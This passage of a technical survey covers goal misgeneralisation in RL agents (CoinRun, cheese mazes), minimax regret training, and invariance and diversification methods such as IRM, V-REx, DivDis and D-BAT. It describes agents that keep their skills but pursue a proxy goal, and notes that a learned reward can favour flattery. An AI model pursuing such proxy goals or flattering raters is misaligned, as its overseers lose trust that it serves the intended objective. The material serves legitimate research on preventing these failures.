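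Inferred labels can also fail without warning. Delzer and Bender used group labels from an automatic tool to choose among models and found that, on one dataset, validation scores no longer had a meaningful relation to test scores. They suspect the tool had found a different spurious correlation from the one they were trying to remove.

### When an agent learns the wrong goal

The same ambiguity arises with goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if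 it had a different goal.

The goal an agent learns depends on its inductive bias. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered more than colour in their mazes. When they trained agents on one target and then on another, the agents kept some preference for the first target's features. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned a much weaker preference for the second target's new features. This suggests that exceptions introduced late in training may correct a wrong goal less well than exceptions present from the start.

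A few exceptions can be enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. When exceptions are rarer than this, the training method has to search for them.

### Regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. In its main example, a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner of most training mazes. The mouse can therefore do well in training either by looking for the cheese or by always running to that corner.

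Each maze is a level, written $\theta$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward it can expect in that level under the goal $R$, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy goal $\tilde R$, here "reach the corner", leads to similar behaviour to the true goal in most training levels but very different behaviour in some others. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount $C$. Distinguishing levels correspond to disambiguating examples.

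Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share after deployment. Training is never perfect, so let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance, the distance from the optimum at which it may stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem covers returns between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

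$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

When the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the tolerance, a policy with the wrong goal can still count as well trained. Suppose that 5 mazes in 1,000 have the cheese away from the corner, and ignore the discount for late rewards. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.995, which is within a tolerance of 0.01 of the perfect score. If 95 per cent of the mazes in deployment have the cheese elsewhere, its average drops to 0.05. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on the inductive bias.

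Minimax regret training replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary, a second program that chooses the levels on which the policy's regret is highest. The aim is a policy whose highest regret is as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Under the second theorem, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

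A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle act optimally in every maze, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any levels the adversary could choose, including the deployment levels. Against the mouse that always runs to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret in those mazes is 1, so a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ rules out this policy.

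The same $\varepsilon$ is much stricter in the second theorem, because the policy must come within 0.01 of the best return in every maze, not just on average. The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a policy. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything relevant about the level. Two mazes may then look identical but require different actions, so some regret is unavoidable. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed that learning can then stall, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where no further improvement is possible, and they proposed a refinement to avoid this.

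### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze:

- **Cheese in the Corner** is the example above.
- **Cheese on a Dish** usually has the cheese on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and Chests** gives a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

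The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Standard training drew new levels from this mix. One regret-based method stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. A second, ACCEL, also made small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and kept the changed levels if their regret was high. In the main experiments, these changes could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

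In Cheese in the Corner, standard training learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. Every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. Standard training also needed about 10 per cent in Keys and Chests, but only 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. When ACCEL had the exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze, it learned the right goal at every share above zero in all three environments.

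Exact regret is rarely available in real tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that computing it requires the optimal policy, which is out of reach in complex environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried an estimate, the best return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current return. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. An agent that collects too many keys rarely scores high in a level with few chests, so the estimate is too low and the adversary passes over the levels that matter most. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues likewise found that existing estimates fail to identify hard levels, and their new estimate identified them better.

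Running standard training for longer eventually overcame the problem in Cheese on a Dish at a share of 0.1 per cent. At lower shares, standard training still had not reached after 1.5 billion steps the level that most regret-based methods reached within 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time per step, which is small compared with the difference in the number of steps.

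The exact thresholds depend on the design of the mazes. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn. When each position appeared once, even standard training was fairly robust at low shares.

### The likeness to group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group, and minimax regret minimises the regret on the worst distribution of levels. In minimax regret, an adversary chooses the levels, which serves the same purpose as the group weights in group DRO. But the adversary doesn't need a list of groups, as group DRO does, and it may be able to create new situations rather than only reweight existing examples.

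They also differ in whether they count unavoidable error. Suppose that 30 per cent of the photos of camels on grass are too blurred for anyone to classify correctly. Group DRO then scores a rule that errs on 8 per cent of cows on sand the same as one that errs on 30 per cent, because the worst group has the same loss either way. Regret subtracts the unavoidable error in each group first. If 8 per cent is the lowest achievable error on cows on sand, the first rule has no regret there and the second has a regret of 22 points.

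Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the equivalent of this in the mazes by having the adversary seek the lowest return instead of the highest regret. It filled about 80 per cent of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) applies regret to supervised learning, aiming for guarantees that hold across a family of reweightings of the training data.

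### Two assumptions

The method assumes that the agent can train in the distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned models of the world make a wide range of situations available. In their main experiments, though, the regret-based methods also failed when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese, it succeeded even from a starting set with no distinguishing levels. This is encouraging, but those edits changed exactly the feature that separates the two goals. In a more complex environment, the designers could not be sure that their generator varies the right feature.

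The second assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If a faulty sensor rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that went to the cheese would have high regret, and training against the adversary would teach it to go to the corner instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in rare cases. The risk is greater when the reward comes from a learned model, as is common in language model post-training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proved that for any fixed average error of a reward model, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a policy trained against that model can still have high regret under the true reward.

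An experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) relaxed the second assumption but kept the first. The agent first trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about reward. It learned to go for the coin, so access to the new situations was enough in that game.

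## Does requiring the same rule in every environment pick out the intended one?

Photos often come with a record of the country or the camera, even when nobody has marked which animals stand on grass. Invariance methods treat each source as an environment and look for a rule that fits all of them in the same way, in the hope that it will also hold in new ones. Developers often destroy the information these methods need by shuffling the sources together. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose makers carefully mixed digits from different writers.

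### Causes and effects of the label

The idea behind these methods is that whatever produces the label should produce it in the same way everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, one of which is a cause of the label $Y$ and the other an effect:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal N(0,1)$$

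Here $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between environments. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10, the weights are 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect, $X_2$. If it is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. A prediction from the cause alone has a weight of 1 in both environments. It is also the only safe prediction, because something in a new environment might set $X_2$ to a million, and any weight on $X_2$ would then give an enormous error.

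Ordinary training on the pooled data puts most of the weight on $X_2$. Group DRO with the environments as groups doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that its solution here corresponds to some weighting of the environments' losses, and every weighting favours $X_2$.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation or IRM, splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. With $R^e$ as the loss in environment $e$, the objective is

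$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for these features in every environment. For the usual losses, this holds when the average label for given features is the same in every environment where those features occur. A representation that discards everything can also satisfy the constraint, so IRM chooses the solution with the lowest loss among those that satisfy it.

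Finding the best classifier for each environment at every training step would be far too slow. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

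### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, the dataset that Creager and colleagues later used for environment inference. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. Some labels are flipped, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Its colour, red or green, agrees 90 per cent of the time in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

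In the pooled training data, the label matches the colour in 85 per cent of cases and the shape in 75 per cent. When colour and shape disagree, the label matches the colour in 65 per cent of cases, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies on colour and fails in the test. The table gives the percentage of labels that match each kind of cue.

| Cue | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
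| Shape | 75 | 75 |
| Colour | 90 | 80 |
| Shape and colour, when they agree | 96 | 92 |
| Colour, when shape disagrees | 75 | 57 |

Only shape is equally reliable in both environments. A classifier that relies on colour should be 90 per cent confident in the first and 80 per cent confident in the second, so no single classifier that uses colour can be optimal in both.

For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error. The best shape rule outputs 0.5 or −0.5 and has a loss of 0.375 in both environments. The best colour rule for the pooled data outputs 0.7 or −0.7 and has losses of 0.185 and 0.325, so ordinary training selects it. But the best colour rule would output ±0.8 for the first environment alone and ±0.6 for the second, so the pooled rule's gradients are −0.07 and +0.07. The shape rule's gradients are both zero. The shape rule's total loss is 0.24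 higher than the pooled colour rule's, but the colour rule also incurs a total penalty of $0.0098\lambda$. The shape rule therefore has a lower sum of loss and penalty than this colour rule once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler test, which is whether the loss is the same in every environment. Their main version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the losses across the $m$ environments:

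$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1,\dots,R_m\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e$$

The shape rule has no variance to penalise, and the colour rule does. A second version, MM-REx, shows the connection with group DRO:

$$\max_{q}\;\big(q_1 R_1 + \dots + q_m R_m\big)\quad\text{with}\quad q_1+\dots+q_m=1\ \text{ and every }\ q_e \ge -c$$

If the constant $c$ is zero, this is group DRO, which picks the colour rule because its worst loss is 0.325, compared with 0.375 for the shape rule. If $c$ is 1, the weights can be 2 on the second environment and −1 on the first, which raises the colour rule's loss to 0.465, above the shape rule's, which stays at 0.375. The colour rule would have this same loss of 0.465 in an unseen environment where colour agrees with the label 70 per cent of the time, so the method has extended the trend from 90 to 80 per cent by one more step.

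These were the original results on Coloured MNIST, as accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO over environments | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The invariance methods came close to the 75 per cent ceiling for rules that ignore colour, but the comparison with ordinary training favoured them. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that the settings for IRMv1 came from a search that used test accuracy, while those for ordinary training were arbitrary. Krueger and colleagues reused the IRMv1 settings.

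The two penalties have different weaknesses. If one country's photos are blurrier than another's, the intended rule has a higher loss on the blurry photos, and V-REx may equalise the losses by making the model worse on the sharp ones. IRM tolerates such differences better in some regression problems, where the noise changes but the best prediction does not. But Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did much better than IRMv1 when the training environments also contained different mixtures of digits or shades. When these differences were large, IRMv1 never beat chance in a search over 340 settings, while V-REx beat it in 2 to 24 per cent of trials, depending on what differed. V-REx was therefore also hard to tune.

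### Too few environments

Several unreliable cues can combine into one that looks reliable across the training environments. Suppose that grass raises a classifier's score for "cow" by 2 points in one country and 1 point in another, that fences raise it by 1 point in the first country and 2 in the second, and that both cues are equally noisy. Together they raise the score by 3 points in both countries, so the combined cue passes the invariance test. The combined cue still fails in a third country with little grass and few fences.

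*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which each environment has its own average values for the spurious features and the input is a linear mixture of all features. In this model, IRM finds the intended rule if there are more environments than independent spurious features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest loss always uses spurious features. A solution that uses only spurious features can even make fewer training errors than the intended rule. Coloured MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature, but animal photos from two countries might have hundreds of spurious background properties.

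With non-linear models, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the spurious features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. In training, it differs from the intended rule on a share of inputs that shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features. With 1,000 such features and a moderate definition of "close", that share is about 3 in 100 trillion. The penalty is therefore also tiny, and on those few inputs the predictor has a lower loss than the intended rule. Far enough from the training environments, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training, and it can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time if the spurious correlations are reversed strongly enough.

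This proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A network's inductive bias might well make such a contrived rule hard to learn, but the penalty can't protect against it, because the rule's penalty is low. The same argument applies to V-REx.

IRM's definition has a related loophole because it compares environments only where the same features occur in both. If the features also reveal the country, for instance through camera tint, there may be no overlap to compare. A network can then satisfy the constraint by learning a separate rule for each country, each optimal there. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the spurious correlation is strong, which the original Coloured MNIST experiment had not revealed.

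### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues simplified Coloured MNIST by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They also changed the percentages, so that shape agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in both training environments, while colour agreed 80 per cent of the time in the first and 75 per cent in the second. Shape is now the better cue as well as the stable one, so the problem should be easier. The table shows the average loss of three rules in the training environments and in a test where colour agrees only 10 per cent of the time.

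| Rule | 80 per cent | 75 per cent | Test, 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 did worse in the test than ordinary training. Its rule outputs 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29, in the direction of shape, when they disagree. The best outputs would be 0.95 and 0.38 in the first environment and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second, so the rule's outputs are too large when the cues agree and too small when they disagree. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would help. In both environments the two errors cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero even though the rule depends on colour.

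More data would not fix this, because the calculation assumes unlimited data from each environment. More environments do not help either if colour agrees with the label more than 72 per cent of the time in all of them. Raising $\lambda$ makes things worse, because it moves the solution steadily from the first row of the table to the third.

When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with these percentages, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally well. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit version.

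Even IRM as defined can select a poor rule when more than one is invariant. In another of their examples, two cues are equally reliable when present, but one appears more often in some environments than in others. If that cue is common in all the training environments, IRM selects the rule that uses it, and the model has little information for making predictions in environments where the cue is rare.

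### Small samples

Sampling makes percentages differ slightly between environments, so requiring exact invariance may rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the shape rule and changed the percentages by at most half a point, as sampling could. The only rule that then satisfied the exact form of the IRMv1 condition was the one that always outputs zero. With a finite $\lambda$, IRMv1 gave reasonable results until $\lambda$ reached a certain value, then abruptly collapsed to the same rule. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Coloured MNIST results, reports this collapse as its most common failure.

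*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with too little data from each environment, IRMv1 can reach a penalty near zero without finding the invariant rule, even when there are in theory enough environments to identify it. A low training penalty is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the invariant rule.

### The DomainBed comparison

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing methods that learn from several environments. They tested nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn, and trained 45,900 networks. The best method averaged 67.2 per cent accuracy, ordinary training 67.0, IRM 66.0 and group DRO 65.5. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of the datasets and found that it did about as well as ordinary training.

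The comparison is not quite a fair test of the theory. In six of the seven datasets, the environments differ in things like drawing style or camera position, which change how the images look but probably not which label is right. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to do well when there is data from many environments and a good enough model could label every image correctly. DomainBed mostly tests this easier case, and with networks much smaller than current pretrained models.

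Coloured MNIST, the exception, shows why IRM is hard to use even where it should help. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5. When they used held-out data from the training environments, both scored about 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. In the training environments, a model that follows the colour is right more often than one that follows the shape, so choosing settings by accuracy favours models that use the spurious feature. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when tuning Just Train Twice, but it is harder to solve here because the test environment is supposed to be unknown.

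### Repairs

IRMv1 fails in the two-bit example because the bad rule has a lower loss than the shape rule and an equally low penalty, so no choice of $\lambda$ makes the shape rule the better solution. But the bad rule's loss differs between environments (0.15 and 0.17), while the shape rule's stays the same. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) therefore added the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 and proved that the two penalties together leave only truly invariant rules in every two-bit problem of this kind.

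Tuning is harder with two penalties to weigh against the loss. Chen and colleagues' method adjusts the weights on these objectives during training to find a solution that can't improve on one without getting worse on another. They report high accuracy on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts between training and use. They also propose a rule for choosing among trained models that takes the penalties into account, which improved the chosen models by up to 10 per cent on three DomainBed datasets. This rule addresses the selection problem more directly than another training objective would. The proof covers only the case of one spurious feature and a shape cue that is equally reliable in every environment.

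Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, changed the condition itself. IRM requires the average label for a given output to stay the same across environments, and they require the average output for a given label to stay the same. In its practical form, their condition for any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

$$\mathbb E_{e_1}[f(x)\,y] = \mathbb E_{e_2}[f(x)\,y]$$

In the two-bit example, let $a$ be the output in the direction of shape when shape and colour agree, and $b$ the output in that direction when they disagree. The condition becomes $0.70a + 0.10b = 0.65a + 0.15b$, which holds only if $a = b$. The output then depends on shape alone, so the condition excludes the false solution of IRMv1.

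For linear problems, Huh and Baidya proved that the method removes all spurious features, without assuming any particular kind of noise. Like IRM, it needs more environments than spurious features. They also report nearly optimal results on image problems. The method assumes, however, that each label is equally common in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that matching outputs for a given label would work on Coloured MNIST but fail if the mixture of digits changed between environments. If one country's cow photos contain more calves, even a rule that looks only at the animal may give different average outputs for "cow".

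### A spurious feature that never varies

If colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in both training environments, every row of the first table would be the same in both columns. The rule that ordinary training finds would satisfy the IRM constraint and have the lowest loss. Its loss would be the same in both environments, so V-REx would not penalise it, and the label-conditioned method would not rule it out either. Adding more environments with the same 90 per cent agreement would not change these results.

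One digit in ten would still be an exception to the correlation, and group DRO could use these exceptions if someone had labelled the colours. Methods that only compare environments can't use them, because the exceptions are equally common everywhere. If the correlation were complete in every environment, neither kind of method would have exceptions to use.

The intended rule can also fail the test. If 10 per cent of the labels were flipped in one environment and 25 per cent in the other, shape would agree with the label 90 per cent of the time in the first and 75 per cent in the second, so IRM would treat it as unstable. Both problems could arise if each group of human raters were treated as an environment. A preference for flattery shared by every group would pass as invariant, while a preference for good answers might not if some groups make more mistakes than others.

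## How are models trained to fit the same data and yet disagree?

Even when animal and background are perfectly correlated in the labelled photos, unlabelled photos from where the model will be used are easy to collect and may include cows on sand. Diversification methods train two or more models that all fit the labelled photos, with a penalty that makes their answers differ on the unlabelled ones. Someone can then use a handful of new labels to choose among the models.

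### Why an ordinary ensemble is not enough

The obvious way to get several hypotheses is to train an ensemble, which means training the same network several times from different random starting points. The members share an architecture, an optimiser and a training set, so they also share an inductive bias. If that bias favours backgrounds, every member classifies by background. D'Amour and colleagues found that random seeds change how models behave in stress tests, but such differences can be far too small to provide the different hypotheses needed here.

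Lee and colleagues compared an ensemble of two networks with a pair of hypotheses trained to differ. They used Waterbirds-CC, a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The ensemble reached 34.8 per cent accuracy on the worst group of test images. Using labelled images to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0 per cent, because the two networks were so similar. The better of the two hypotheses trained to differ, also chosen using labelled images, reached 82.4 per cent.

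An ensemble can also fail because all its members learn the same mix of features. In a small task with three equally predictive input features, independently trained networks each relied about equally on all three. Networks trained to differ came much closer to using one feature each.

### DivDis: independent answers

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate. It uses a single network with several heads, which are small output layers that each turn the network's shared features into an answer. One training step goes as follows:

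1. Draw a batch of labelled photos and compute each head's ordinary loss on them.
2. Draw a batch of unlabelled photos and estimate how often each combination of answers occurs, such as "cow" from one head and "camel" from the other.
3. Compute how far these answers are from being statistically independent.
4. Adjust the network to reduce both the ordinary losses and the dependence.

The measure of dependence is mutual information. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled photos on which head 1 answers $a$ and head 2 answers $b$, and $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(b)$ are the shares for each head alone, it is

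$$I(f_1,f_2)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled photos, 250 for each combination of animal and background. If both heads classify by background, they both answer "cow" on the same 500 photos and "camel" on the other 500, and the mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible value for two answers. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four combinations of answers occurs on 250 photos, and the mutual information is zero.

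If DivDis penalised only agreement, a head could avoid the penalty by giving the opposite of the other head's answer on every new photo while still relying on the background. Lee and colleagues therefore penalise mutual information, which is 0.69 both for two heads that always disagree in this way and for two identical heads.

Independence also has a trivial solution, since a head that answers "cow" to every new photo is independent of any other head. The full objective therefore has a third term:

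$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D\big(p_i\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss on labelled data, and $D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$ measures how far a head's mix of answers is from an expected mix $\bar p$, usually the mix of labels in the training set. Removing the $D$ term lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 82.4 to 77.5 per cent but made hardly any difference on two CelebA tasks. A DivDis training step takes roughly twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one, mainly because the network must process a second batch of photos.

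In a toy task, the two heads first learned nearly the same rule and diverged only after fitting the labelled data. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on benchmarks that Lee and colleagues altered to make the correlation in the training data complete.

| Intended and spurious features | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, background | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
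| Open mouth, lipstick | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractiveness, smile | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Sentence relation, negation | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Only DivDis used the unlabelled data, and Lee and colleagues expected the other methods to fail without exceptions to learn from. The baseline is also uncertain, because ordinary training scored 7.0 per cent on the birds, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured 38.4 per cent under a complete correlation. The gap to DivDis is still large on three of the four tasks.

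On another task, where wavy hair was the intended feature and high cheekbones the spurious one, DivDis scored 67.1 per cent, below ordinary training (71.9) and well below group DRO (83.7). Ordinary training classified 87.0 per cent of all the test photos correctly, which suggests that the network was biased towards the hair from the start. Forcing two heads to disagree brings little benefit in such a case and may do harm.

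The gain was also small on a naturally occurring spurious feature. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.717 to 0.737. Even this gain relied on Lee and colleagues selecting the unlabelled X-rays so that images with and without a drain were equally common, which required knowing about the drains.

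### D-BAT: opposite answers

At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced D-BAT, or diversity-by-disagreement training, in *Agree to Disagree*. They start from a worst case. Suppose that ordinary training has produced a background classifier. The intended rule also fits the training data, so it can't differ from the background classifier on new photos by more than the most different hypothesis that fits. D-BAT tries to find this most different hypothesis:

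1. Train a model $f_1$ in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Train a separate model $f_2$ on the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with $f_1$ on each unlabelled photo.
3. To get more models, repeat the second step with a penalty for agreeing with any of the earlier ones.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each answer for a photo $x$, the penalty is

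$$A(x)=-\log\big(p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel})+p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. When both are 99 per cent sure of "cow", this probability is about 2 per cent and the penalty is 3.9. When $f_2$ is instead 99 per cent sure of "camel", the penalty is 0.02. A constant $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. Because the penalty is a sum over single photos, it works with small batches, whereas mutual information requires an estimate over many photos at once.

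Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at the same time. This was unstable, and in their toy task it produced two fairly complicated hypotheses, neither of which was the simplest. They wanted to keep the simplest one because nobody knows in advance that it is wrong.

The researchers tested D-BAT on three image sets in which a spurious feature was completely correlated with the label. On digits whose ten colours matched their ten shapes, ordinary training reached 12.3 per cent accuracy, and the better of two D-BAT models reached 90.2 per cent. Accuracy rose from 52.9 to 94.8 per cent on images that joined a digit to a coat or dress, and from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent on digits joined to cars or trucks. They picked the better model using validation images in which the spurious feature was random, which required new labels.

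The unlabelled images can come from somewhere other than where the model will be used, but the method then tends to work less well. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled images of cars and trucks with images of frogs, cats and other classes, D-BAT's accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3 to 58.0 per cent. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no labelled training images, ordinary training reached 80.3 per cent accuracy. D-BAT reached 93.1 per cent with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8 per cent with images from another hospital. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DivDis reached 90.4 per cent, also with unlabelled images from another hospital.

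Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, because two models that contradict each other on every unlabelled photo get the worst possible score. Lee and colleagues had chosen it for this property. Which of them is right depends on the unlabelled photos. If these show only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal rule and the background rule contradict each other every time, so a loss that penalises total contradiction would discourage the right pair. If the photos also include cows on grass, both rules correctly label those as cows, and two models that contradict each other on every photo cannot both get them right.

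### Two rules in a square

Benoit and colleagues made this dependence exact with a two-dimensional example. The inputs are points in a square divided into four equal quadrants. The labelled points lie only in the upper left quadrant, where the label is 0, and the lower right, where it is 1. A hypothesis is a straight line through the centre of the square, and either side can be labelled 1, with the other labelled 0.

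The intended rule is the vertical line, with points to its right labelled 1, and the spurious rule is the horizontal line, with points below it labelled 1. Both rules classify every labelled point correctly, but they disagree everywhere in the upper right and lower left quadrants. Benoit and colleagues assume that ordinary training produces the horizontal line, then ask which line each loss would lead to as the second hypothesis.

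The answer depends on how often the two rules disagree on the unlabelled points. The papers express this rate in different ways, so the table converts their measures for two rules that each give the two answers equally often.

| Measure | Always agree | Agree half the time | Never agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate, or mix rate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spurious ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0 | −1 |

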